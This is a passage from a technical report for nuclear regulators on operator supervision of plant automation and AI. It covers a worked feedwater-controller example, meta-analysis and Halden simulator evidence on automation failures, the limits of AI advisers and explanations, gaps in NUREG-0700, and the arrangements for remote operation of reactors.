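| 02:30 | The pump weakens further, and the valve reaches 90%. | Sees a level of 50% and no alarms, and turns to other work. |
| 02:41 | The valve is fully open, and the level begins to fall. | Takes the small drop for normal variation. |
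| 02:43 | The controller switches to manual. The level is 48%. | Is answering a routine call and misses the new mode label. |
| 02:45 | A low-level alarm sounds at 42%. | Waits for the controller to restore the level. |
| 02:46 | The level is 39%. | Raises the controller's target level, which has no effect in manual. |
| 02:47 | The level is 36%. | Notices the mode, assumes that the controller has failed, and tries to open a valve that is already fully open. |
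| 02:48 | The level is 33%. | Checks the pump, finds the low flow and looks for the right procedure. |
| 02:51 | The level passes 25%. The protection system shuts down the reactor and starts the auxiliary pump. | Has the right diagnosis but has not yet acted on it. |

The plant stays safe because the protection system works. If the auxiliary pump also failed to start, the crew would face a second problem while still dealing with the first.

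The operator had eight minutes between the handover and the shutdown, and spent the first four believing that the controller was still operating. The forty minutes before the handover mattered more, because an alert at 02:30 that the valve had reached 90% and was still opening would have left time to start a standby pump or reduce power. The level alarm could not give that warning because the controller was keeping the level normal.

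### Does more automation make failures worse?

An invented case can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often more automation leads to worse failures. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published the main attempt to measure this, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation is predicted to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but to leave people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

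The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated. A version counted as more automated if it did a larger share of one stage of the work or took on a later stage. The stages are, in order, collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It then ranked the results and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 that every increase went with a lower one.

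| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results point in the predicted direction, but the evidence is much stronger for the routine benefit (p = 0.0005) than for the other three. The p-value is 0.03 for performance after a breakdown, just under the usual threshold of 0.05 for situation awareness, and just over it for workload. These tests were one-sided, meaning they can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and of the results in the table, only the routine benefit would remain below 0.05.

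The correlations also do not measure how large the harm is. Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts had to work with rankings. A two-second delay in an operator's response could produce the same figure as a two-minute delay. The method might also understate the pattern, since it counted any difference that was not statistically significant as no difference.

Across the six experiments that compared automation that interprets information with automation that chooses actions, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. This suggests that operators recover much better if they still make some of the decisions. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both used students. The analysts also looked for a boundary between interpreting and choosing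 only after seeing the main results, so it is a good hypothesis to test in a control room but not yet a plant design rule.

### Experiments with reactor operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institutt for energiteknikk doubt that these results apply to complex plants. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured how people performed after the automation broke down, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

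Nuclear simulators offered a more realistic test. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four older studies, three of them from the Halden laboratory in Norway.

In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the researchers expected many crews to be out of the loop. They searched the performance data, videos, simulator logs and interviews, and a process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew appeared to be in the loop. After experts analysed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

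A 1998 study raised doubts about whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in realistic work. Three experts had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how often and how long the controllers, protections and automatic programs had acted, and how often people had taken over from them. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgement. Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification by choosing a different formula.

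The remaining studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. One took place in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no measurable effect on how participants handled failures or on their situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

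The other 2002 study, at Halden, used licensed crews and a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. It became central to the dispute after Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a manual procedure and with three increasingly automated ones. In some trials a valve failed to close, and the crews handled this fault about equally well at every degree of automation. Their workload did not change. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The improvement was large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared of 0.30) but only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

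### Why do the results disagree?

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argue that the Halden experiment tested the wrong failure, because the valve broke while the computerised procedure kept working. An assistant that helps a crew through a fault might well help more when it does more of the work. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to remove the procedure system partway through or make it recommend a wrong step. This is their strongest criticism, since the lumberjack effect is a prediction about what happens when people lose help they had come to rely on.

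They also dispute the finding on situation awareness. For the Halden measure, operators were asked how important various plant readings were in a given situation, not what the current values were. An operator in the feedwater example could correctly rate the valve's position as very important without knowing that it had reached 90%. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure because it had responded to changes in the scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment. This evidence shows that the measure captures something real, but not that it captures awareness of a changing plant.

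The crews' own ratings fit the prediction better. As automation increased, crews reported more difficulty with being out of the loop, and this trend was statistically clearer than the one for situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave the trend in the ratings too little weight. The ratings are evidence of how the work felt, but crews can feel detached and still perform well, as these crews apparently did.

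Two of the objections concern what the experiment could have detected. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a moderate decline in performance. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion.

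Differences between the participants probably explain less than they seem to. Licensed operators know the plant, work in crews and have procedures for most faults, which could protect them when automation fails. But if expertise were the main reason for the Halden result, the engineers at the French simulator should have struggled more as automation increased. They did not, although that experiment was small. Results from novices can also hold for experts. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator and reported that this test further validated the findings. Those experiments concerned ordinary tasks, so they do not settle what happens when automation fails.

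The type of task may matter more. A laboratory task usually has one automated function and few other sources of information, so a participant who loses that function has little left. A reactor crew that loses one aid still has many others. Whether automation harms performance therefore depends on what else the operators have to work with.

Neither side's experiments cover the failure in the feedwater example very well. The pump failed, as the valve did at Halden, but the controller's correct response hid the fault and then left the operator to deal with it. It is hard to call this an automation failure, although it would not have happened in the same way without automation. The 2009 Halden study came closer because it combined extensive automation with real demands on the operators. But it was exploratory, varied several other things at once and concentrated on high automation, so it could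 not show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for people doing fairly simple tasks when an aid suddenly stops working. Nobody has shown it in licensed crews, and the best-known nuclear experiment was not a fair test of it. An applicant should not cite the Halden results as proof that its operators will cope when automation fails. A reviewer also cannot predict from a plant's level of automation how well its crew will recover.

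Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had tried a fixed scale of automation levels and then abandoned it. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a single scale. The five-level scale in NUREG-0711 still helps a reviewer describe who does what, but it is a weak basis for predicting surprises.

Newer work has not resolved the question. To study workload, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had the same participants carry out a simulated nuclear emergency procedure at two levels of automation. The study is useful for designing procedures, but workload is only one part of the predicted trade-off. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings for cars that steer and control their speed under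 a driver's supervision. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Do better displays prevent surprises?

If hidden activity causes surprises, an obvious remedy is to show operators what the automation is doing. Wickens argued in a 2021 talk for NASA that this transparency supports situation awareness and so reduces the damage when automation fails. Designers can provide it without first settling how much harm automation does.

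"Transparency" can mean opposite things. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation that people can see into from automation that they see through, which is so unobtrusive that they feel they are controlling the process directly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function of the second kind, and *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the aircraft's two crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. When an applicant calls its automation transparent, a reviewer should check which meaning the applicant intends.

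The most relevant evidence on making automation's activity visible to operators comes from three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope nuclear simulators. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, first studied automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, including interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold readings steady, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. In two experiments, displays that showed what this automation was doing appeared to improve human performance. For the feedwater controller, such a display might show the valve's position beside the water level and mark the limit of the controller's range.

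The third experiment did not show the same benefit. In that experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays represented it as an agent with its own activity. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to this kind of automation. The experiments do not establish why the benefit did not recur. One possibility is that a valve's position is simple to understand, whereas an account of a whole procedure gives the crew more information to follow while they watch the plant.

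Research outside the nuclear industry is mixed too. US military researchers developed a model of what a computer agent should reveal to support its user's situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model and found that task performance sometimes improved as predicted, but not always. Situation awareness improved slightly in one experiment and not at all in another. The displays implemented the model differently, so a disappointing result could reflect a poor display, a poor model or both.

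More recent results are encouraging for a narrower purpose, deciding when to accept automated advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied people who controlled uninhabited vehicles with a decision aid. Greater transparency helped them use the aid more accurately, but letting them choose how much information to see brought no further improvement over a fixed setting. Plant designers therefore have some reason to decide what the display shows rather than leave that choice to each operator.

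### What should a reviewer ask?

Existing guidance already covers part of this problem. NUREG-0711 addresses how operators monitor automation and recognise its failure. The Part 53 requirements that the NRC lists for its reviewers include automatic indication that a safety system is bypassed or operable, and direct indication of whether equipment can perform its safety function. The guidance has gaps when automation works as designed, or when it controls equipment that is not part of a safety system.

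| Subject | Question for the applicant | What existing criteria cover | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | Which modes can the automation enter without a command, and how will operators notice? | NUREG-0700 has criteria for interfaces to automation | A label can meet a display guideline and still go unnoticed during a busy shift |
| Modes | Does any control stop working, or do something different, after a mode change? | Task analysis identifies the controls that each task needs | The analysis may assume that the operator knows the current mode |
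| Handovers | What makes the automation give up, how much warning does it give, and how much time is left? | NUREG-0711 compares the time required with the time available for important human actions | Handovers that lead to actions outside that list, and time that operators lose to a wrong first diagnosis |
| Feedback | Can operators see how hard the automation is working and how close it is to its limits? | Part 53 requires indication of the status of safety equipment | Controllers outside the safety systems, such as the one for main feedwater |
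| Feedback | If the automation is wrong, which independent reading would reveal it? | The validation sample must include the monitoring of automation that matters to risk | Faults that the automation conceals while working correctly |

Reviewers need to be especially careful about when they start timing a handover. Their estimate of the time required should include the time the crew takes to work out what has happened, preferably measured in trials where the crew does not know that a handover is coming. In the feedwater example, the operator spent the first two minutes after the low-level alarm waiting for a controller that had already disengaged and adjusting a target that no longer had any effect, then another minute trying to open a valve that was already fully open. That left three of the six minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. If the required actions took three minutes, the operator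 would have had no margin, although an analyst who counted from the alarm would have found three minutes to spare.

A reviewer can look for concealed faults before a simulator exists. The applicant could list each fault that its automation can compensate for, how long it can do so, and what the operators would see in the meantime. For the invented controller, the list would show that it can compensate for a weakening pump for about 40 minutes, while operators see a normal water level and no alarm.

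## What does AI add that reviews of conventional automation miss?

An engineer can list the faults that a feedwater controller will hide, because the controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. A program built by machine learning has no such rules to read. Its developers collect examples, such as thousands of simulated pump failures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output fits the examples. An engineer has to test the program to find out how it responds to a new fault, and the tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

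Operators can trust an AI system too much or lose track of what it is doing, as with any other automation, and existing review guidance addresses much of that. But some of the guidance assumes the designer knows in advance when the automation will work, which is hard to establish for a system that learned from data.

### Where plants use AI today

Some AI in the nuclear industry processes records. The programme of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a talk by Gene Kelly of the utility Exelon on automating the company's corrective action programme, through which staff report problems and the plant tracks their repair. David Olack of the Electric Power Research Institute spoke about mining plants' maintenance data. These applications do not control plant equipment, but they can still affect safety. If software classifies a report of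 an overheating pump bearing as routine maintenance, the repair may come too late, and the operator who needs the pump may never learn of the report.

HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, expects that new reactor designs may combine AI with high levels of automation to cut staffing significantly, and that one control centre may eventually operate many reactors across a region. At the NRC's 2026 conference session *Me, Myself, and AI*, the chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor was due to speak on reimagining the industry with AI, and Andreas Bye of the Halden project on how keeping a human in the loop enables faster deployment.

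Keeping a person in the loop appeals to developers because they have less to prove about an AI system if someone can catch its mistakes. This argument holds only if that person can catch them. It also conflicts with the aim of cutting staff, because a smaller crew has less time to check the AI's recommendations.

### Four properties that make supervision harder

Not all learned systems have every property described here. Engineers can read a small decision tree in full, for example, and only a system that accepts ordinary language can react to how someone words a question.

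The most important difference is that a learned system can perform very well on situations that resemble its training data and badly on others, with no clear boundary between them. Designers of conventional automation usually choose its limits and write them down. A learned system's limits depend instead on which examples its developers collected, and a situation that looks ordinary to an operator may be unlike any of them.

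An AI system can also show high confidence in a wrong answer. Many programs display a percentage beside their answer, which operators will naturally read as the chance that the answer is correct. That reading is fair only if the percentage is calibrated, meaning that answers displayed with 95% are correct about 95% of the time. Developers can check calibration on test cases, but the result may not hold for unfamiliar faults, when operators need the percentage most.

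Often nobody can inspect the reasons for an AI system's answer. A large model may combine its inputs through millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a step a person would recognise. Developers can add a second program to explain the answer, for instance by showing which readings affected it most. The explanation may be useful, but it simplifies the calculation and can leave out whatever went wrong.

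Finally, a language model's answers can vary with the wording of the question. An operator who types "Why is feedwater flow low?" may get a different diagnosis from a colleague who types "Has the flow meter failed?" The second question suggests an answer, and the model may elaborate on it. Some models can also answer identical questions differently, because the software picks each word partly at random. A conventional computerised procedure gives the same result whenever the plant is in the same state, so two operators who disagree can be sure they saw the same advice.

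### Filtering, advising and acting

How much each property matters depends on what the AI does.

AI that filters information or predicts events determines what the operator looks at. Suppose an upset triggers 200 alarms and a filter shows the crew 20 of them. If one in 60 of the hidden alarms mattered, the crew would miss three, and nothing on the screen would suggest it. The main concern is errors on events outside the training data, because the filter is most likely to mishandle unusual events, which are also the ones the crew most needs to know about. Explanations do little to help, since operators cannot ask why an alarm is missing if they do not know it was triggered.

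A failure to act is easier to detect in conventional automation than in AI. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, Revision 3) says operators should be alerted when automation fails to start on its own. The NRC's example is an alarm for an auxiliary feedwater pump that has not started within a set time of receiving its start signal. A designer can build that alarm because the pump has a start signal and a deadline. An AI system that predicts pump failures from vibration data has neither, so no simple alarm can show that it failed to issue a warning when it should have.

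The five-level scale of automation is a poor guide to this risk. A plant with an alarm filter could still count as manually operated, because people take every action. Yet the filter may influence the outcome more than an automatic valve does, since it affects the crew's understanding of the whole plant.

An advisory AI recommends a diagnosis or an action, and the operator decides. The greatest danger is a confident wrong answer, especially when the operator cannot inspect the reasons for it or gets different answers by rephrasing the question. The operator's authority to decide gives little protection if the operator lacks the time or information to check the advice.

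The NRC's criteria for computer-based procedures are a good starting point for this role. Operators should be able to verify the computer's assessment of the plant and override any of its evaluations. If an operator's action conflicts with an evaluation, any alert should be advisory, and training should ensure that operators are not reluctant to go against the computer. The NRC also warns of "underspecification", in which the computer's logic for a step omits considerations that a person would take into account. Reviewers can look for such omissions in written logic by comparing it with the procedure, but in a machine-learning adviser they can only look for the effects.

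AI that acts, such as the load-following system of the invented microreactor, changes the plant directly. Errors it makes in conditions outside its training data matter most because they may affect the plant before anyone has read an explanation. The operator needs to know the goal, how close the system is to its limits and how to stop it. If people set that goal in ordinary language, it can be ambiguous, since "reduce power gently" can mean different rates to a dispatcher and a reactor operator.

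At the top level of the NRC's automation scale, operators normally cannot disable the automation. This makes sense for a reactor protection system, because an operator who has misread an accident could otherwise switch off the equipment that would end it, but less sense for a learned controller whose mistakes an operator is supposed to correct. The NRC's general rule is that operators should be able to redirect automation, stop it and take over, except where the automation is mandatory or does something beyond human ability. A reviewer should find out whether the applicant claims that exception for an AI controller, and on what grounds.

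### A sensor fault that the training data left out

An invented example shows how several ordinary safeguards can fail together. Suppose the plant with the feedwater controller described earlier adds a diagnostic adviser that reads the water level, valve position, feedwater flow into the steam generator and steam flow out of it. Its developers trained it on simulated examples of four faults: a weakening feedwater pump, a leaking feedwater pipe, a flow meter that reads low and a level sensor that freezes. They did not include a level sensor whose reading drifts slowly upwards.

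At 10:00 the level sensor starts to drift upward by half a percentage point a minute, and the controller responds by closing the valve slightly. Less water now enters the steam generator than leaves it as steam, so the true level falls while the display stays close to 50%. By 10:20 the true level is 40%. The feedwater meter shows 97% of normal flow, the steam meter shows 100%, and the valve has moved from 70% open to 68%.

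These readings cannot all be right, because the level should be falling if more water leaves than enters. Either the level sensor or one of the flow meters must be wrong. The adviser compares the readings with its four known faults, gives each a score for how well it fits, and converts the scores into percentages with a common formula:

confidence in a fault = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all listed faults

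| Fault on the adviser's list | Score | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater flow meter reads low | 6.0 | 94.8% |
| Feedwater pump is weakening | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Feedwater pipe is leaking | 2.0 | 1.7% |
| Level sensor is frozen | 1.0 | 0.6% |

The formula makes the four percentages add up to 100 even when the actual fault is not on the list. The 94.8% figure means that a faulty flow meter fits the readings much better than the other three explanations, not that the meter is 94.8% likely to be faulty, although the operator has good reason to read it that way.

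The adviser recommends continuing to operate and calibrating the flow meter. When the operator asks why, the screen shows the two readings that mattered most, a steady level and a feedwater flow below the steam flow. The operator checks both against the main display, and they match. The explanation reports the readings accurately, but one comes from the faulty sensor, so this check only makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

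If nobody intervenes, the true level reaches 25% at 10:50. The protection system, which has its own level sensors, then shuts down the reactor and starts the auxiliary pump. The operator had half an hour after the advice appeared to find the real fault. The valve's movement was a clue, because this controller responds only to the level and would not have moved the valve in response to a wrong flow reading.

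A simple comparison between two level sensors would have worked better than the adviser. An alarm set to sound whenever they differed by five percentage points would have gone off at 10:10, ten minutes before the wrong diagnosis. Reviewers already have guidance on degraded instrumentation. NUREG-0700 has a chapter on it, and *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance for reviewing how these conditions affect operators. A reviewer should check that the applicant has applied such guidance to the adviser's inputs as well as to the readings that operators see.

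The developers could also add a detector that compares each combination of readings with the training data and warns the operator when the combination is unfamiliar. This would address the cause more directly, but a detector that runs once a minute and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would produce about 14 false warnings a day. Two people supervising six reactors would get about 86 a day and might soon start ignoring them. A less sensitive detector would produce fewer false warnings but might miss the slow drift.

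Overall test accuracy would not reveal the weakness. Suppose the adviser correctly diagnoses 980 of 1,000 test cases involving its four known faults. Adding 20 cases of sensor drift, all of which it gets wrong, would lower its accuracy only from 98% to 96%. A reviewer should ask for separate results for each fault. It would also help if the developers removed one known fault from the training data and then tested the adviser on it. This would show whether the displayed confidence falls when the right answer is not on the list, although it cannot predict performance on every unknown fault.

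### How much of this does NUREG-0700 cover?

The automation chapter of NUREG-0700 is more useful for AI than its general wording might suggest. It covers automation that hides a fault, using the example of a leaking tank that automation keeps full for as long as it can pump in enough water. The display should therefore show both the automation and the equipment it controls. The chapter's criteria for mode changes would also have helped the operator in the earlier feedwater example, because they call for notice before an automatic change and again when it happens.

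The difficulties begin with criteria that depend on knowing the automation's limits. One such criterion is that the display should warn operators when conditions are outside the range in which the automation works reliably. The NRC gives the example of measured values that must stay within specified ranges. In the sensor example, all four readings were within their normal ranges, but their combination was unfamiliar. The display should also show how reliable the automation is in the current situation, perhaps with a green, yellow or red code. An engineer who did not know about the gap in the training data would have programmed the display to show green.

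| Property or need | What the automation criteria already address | Coverage | What the reviewer still has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Operators can redirect or stop most automation and assume control | Covered | Whether they can recognise the need in time |
| Changes of mode | A conspicuous mode display, and notice before and during automatic changes | Covered | Whether busy operators notice it |
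| Errors outside the training data | Warnings when conditions leave the reliable range | Partly covered | Whether the system can detect unfamiliar combinations of normal readings |
| Confident but wrong output | Information about reliability in the current situation, and about the certainty of an operator support system | Partly covered | Whether the displayed confidence matches actual accuracy, including for unusual faults |
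| Reasons that nobody can inspect | Information about inputs and reasoning, and a way to query the basis for a recommendation | Partly covered | Whether explanations reflect the calculation and help operators reject bad advice |
| Missed events | An alert when automation fails to start on demand | Partly covered | How often the AI misses events for which there is no start signal |
| Answers that vary with wording | No specific criterion among those for displays, alerts, interaction, modes and levels | Missing from these criteria | Whether different wordings lead to different actions |

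A reviewer could examine the last property with a fairly simple test. The applicant would freeze a simulator in one plant state, have operators write 50 versions of the same question, and record what the language model recommends each time, ignoring differences in style. If 46 versions led to the correct pump and four to the wrong one, the applicant would need to restrict how operators can phrase questions or show that operators would notice the error. The applicant should also repeat identical questions to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

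Revision 4 does not appear to close these gaps. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists minor updates to the sections on information displays, user interaction, large panels, soft controls and communication systems, along with a new section on how interface resources should work together. It does not list updates to the automation section, though it describes general changes to readability and formatting throughout.

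The NRC tells reviewers that its automation guidance "is incomplete". The guidance has no unique criteria for fully automated systems, so reviewers must apply the general ones. For adaptive automation, which an earlier NRC evaluation examined, the gaps include what should trigger a change in how work is divided between operators and the automation.

This admission concerns how much of the work the automation does, but the properties of learned systems can cause problems at any level of automation, including when the AI only filters alarms and people do everything else. A reviewer who had criteria for fully automated plants would therefore still have no way to judge the diagnostic adviser.

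### Would explanations help operators reject wrong advice?

Explanations can persuade operators to use good advice, and they can help operators recognise bad advice. NUREG-0700 says operators should be able to query the basis for a recommendation so that they can interpret and verify it, but the NRC's reason is that operators will not use automation they do not understand. An explanation could overcome that reluctance without making wrong advice easier to detect.

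Average performance can hide the difference. Suppose that operators receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. In these invented results, explanations make the operators more willing to accept both kinds:

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 86 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
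| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 89 |

An applicant could truthfully report that explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 78% to 89%, even though the same explanations halved the number of wrong recommendations that operators caught. If rejecting a good recommendation loses only a few minutes but accepting a bad one can damage the plant, the explanations may make things worse overall. If each good recommendation rejected counts as 1 unit of harm and each bad one accepted counts as 10, total harm rises from 58 units to 74.

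In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues with uninhabited vehicles, transparency helped people use a decision aid more accurately. This is encouraging but not enough to approve an AI adviser for a reactor, because the participants had a different task and plant operators have other instruments, procedures and colleagues to consult. An applicant would need results from its own operators, reported separately for right and wrong advice.

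The NRC's simulator research offers a partial model for such a trial. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, studied how the level of automation and the demands of a task affect workload, performance and trust in simulated plant operations. A trial of AI advice would also have to vary whether the advice is correct. The experimenters would need to insert wrong recommendations, because an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time would on average make fewer than one error in 20 scenarios. But too many inserted errors would teach participants to distrust an adviser that they might trust after a year of good service.

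The content of an explanation probably matters more than its length. In the sensor example, the operator saw which readings supported the diagnosis but not which readings could have disproved it. A better display would show that the adviser used only one level sensor and put the second sensor's reading alongside the first. The operator could then check the diagnosis against evidence the adviser had not used. NUREG-0700 already calls for information about the automation's inputs and their quality, so a reviewer has some basis for requesting such a display.

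When explanations are long, the NRC advises giving operators a brief version first and letting them ask for more. This keeps workload down in routine use, but an operator who sees a plausible summary may have no reason to open the detailed version. It would be safer to mention any missing or conflicting evidence in the brief version.

### Reviewing AI before the guidance is ready

The NRC is working on the problem. RIL 2026-02, *Autonomous Operations for Advanced Reactors*, assesses the need for a technical basis and was published on 1 May 2026, according to the NRC's list of *Research Information Letters* (2026). According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the letter defines autonomy and autonomous operations, explores the human factors considerations at higher levels of autonomy, and examines how these affect the need for review guidance.

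Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, produced with the NRC, is an earlier step in the same work. It surveys public information on how advanced reactors might use high levels of automation, up to full autonomy, and begins to identify the implications for human factors. It leaves whether existing guidance is adequate to possible future reports. NRC staff are also reconsidering how designers divide work between people and machines. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues reviewed the literature in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* to understand the effect of new automation and AI in control rooms. They argue that operators will need new kinds of information to work well with more capable machines and keep their situation awareness.

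Reviewers who receive an application before this work is finished can apply the general design principles in NUREG-0700 to novel interfaces. NUREG-0700 also includes additional guidance for topics on which the evidence does not yet support detailed criteria, and the NRC expects reviewers to handle these topics case by case. For plants with little operating experience, reviewers should also consider whether the applicant's tests make up for the lack of it. For an AI adviser, those tests would include unfamiliar faults and deliberately wrong advice, as well as a demonstration that the adviser usually gives the right answer.

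Reviewers should also consider the issues the NRC lists for autonomous plants. These include how the applicant manages degraded conditions and automation failures, which human actions remain necessary, and whether the interface helps operators maintain situation awareness, avoid mode confusion and trust the automation to the right extent. Another issue is that removing operators may remove an independent layer of protection. That layer can also be lost when the AI only advises operators. If the safety case counts the operator as a check on the AI, but all the operator's information comes through the AI, the plant has one layer of protection where the applicant has counted two.

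Under case-by-case review, two reviewers can reach different decisions about the same system. One might accept the diagnostic adviser because its display shows its inputs, its confidence and an explanation, as the existing criteria call for. Another might reject it because nobody had tested it on a drifting sensor. The second reviewer would have the better argument but no specific criterion to cite, and the applicant could reasonably object that the NRC had never told it to perform that test. The NRC and the applicant would therefore do best to agree, before the developers finish training the system, on which faults outside its training data to test.

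## What changes when a plant is operated from another site?

When the diagnostic adviser identified the wrong instrument as faulty, the operator could have sent a colleague to look at the feedwater equipment. An operator at a centre 300 kilometres away may have nobody at the plant to send. Almost all their information about the reactor comes over a data link, which can slow down, fail or carry false readings.

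The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory define remote operation as command and control of a reactor from outside the site boundary. If people outside the boundary only observe plant data, without command and control, that is remote monitoring. Distance alone does not make operation remote, since operators in an ordinary control room already start pumps in other buildings from a panel.

### Four control room arrangements

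The two organisations held a workshop with the nuclear industry in early 2024. Developers' plans ranged from no remote operation to remote monitoring of nearly autonomous reactors. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues followed this up by describing four possible arrangements in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*.

| Arrangement | Who commands the reactor | What remains at the site | Remote operation? |
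|---|---|---|---|
| Local control room | A crew on site | A full control room | No |
| Local control room with remote monitoring | A crew on site, while off-site staff watch plant data | A full control room | No |
| Remote centre with a local control room | A crew at the centre, but staff on site can take over | A full set of displays and controls | Yes |
| Remote centre without a local control room | A crew at the centre | A few displays and controls, perhaps a shutdown panel, and possibly no permanent staff | Yes |

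Real designs may fall between the last two, for example with a local room that has only some of the controls. The hypothetical microreactor that powers a mine and a town has a remote centre and no local control room. Developers move in this direction to reduce costs. Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues (2023) argue in *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* that microreactors must use remote monitoring and control to compete with existing generators. But the arrangement that saves the most staff also leaves the fewest people at the reactor when something goes wrong.

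### When does monitoring become operation?

In remote monitoring, the crew on site keeps the controls, but off-site staff usually do more than watch, which makes it harder to review than it looks. They might recommend that the crew open and close a valve to test it, or an off-site supervisor might tell the crew to raise power. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that the boundary of remote monitoring may depend on who makes the decisions and who handles the controls. When an off-site supervisor orders a power increase, the crew handles the controls but the supervisor makes the decision.

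Recommendations are harder to classify. Suppose an off-site engineer has three weeks of vibration data and tells the crew that a pump will probably fail within the hour. The crew can see only the current vibration reading, which is normal. The operators are formally free to reject the advice, but they have no way to check it. If they always follow such advice, the off-site engineers are in practice running part of the plant. A reviewer could ask whether the crew can see the data behind a recommendation, who is responsible for the result, and how often crews have rejected one.

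Dividing responsibility between the local control room and the remote centre is harder in an emergency. Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström (2026), in *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors*, interviewed three experts and held workshops with seven more. The industry professionals agreed that the local control room should remain responsible for operation in abnormal conditions and emergencies. The remote centre would support it, partly by watching the other reactors while the local shift deals with the fault. This division is sensible until the centre's staff notice a second problem. They then have to interrupt a crew that is already busy, unless they have the authority to act themselves. That authority would make them remote operators, and the applicant should have designed and staffed the centre for that role.

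A finer scale comes from an Idaho National Laboratory report on security, *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*. It has five classes:

1. Off-site staff only monitor.
2. They can send commands from a pre-approved list.
3. They can control equipment that does not matter to safety.
4. They can control safety-significant systems.
5. They can control safety-related systems, the category with the strictest requirements.

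US plants already use the first class. The report finds that the second and third may be possible under US security rules, but the last two would probably be very difficult or even infeasible.

This finding could conflict with Part 53's requirement for immediate shutdown from the operators' location. If the shutdown system is safety-related, an off-site shutdown button might fall into the class the laboratory considers least practical. A developer might instead put a single shutdown request on the pre-approved list and have equipment at the plant carry it out. The developer should settle with the NRC whether that would satisfy both sets of rules before anyone builds the centre.

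### Knowing the plant through a data link

A remote operator learns about a grinding bearing or an overheated room only if the designer anticipated the need and installed a camera or sensor. Without such cues, operators find readings harder to understand and depend more on training and their mental picture of the plant to predict what will happen next.

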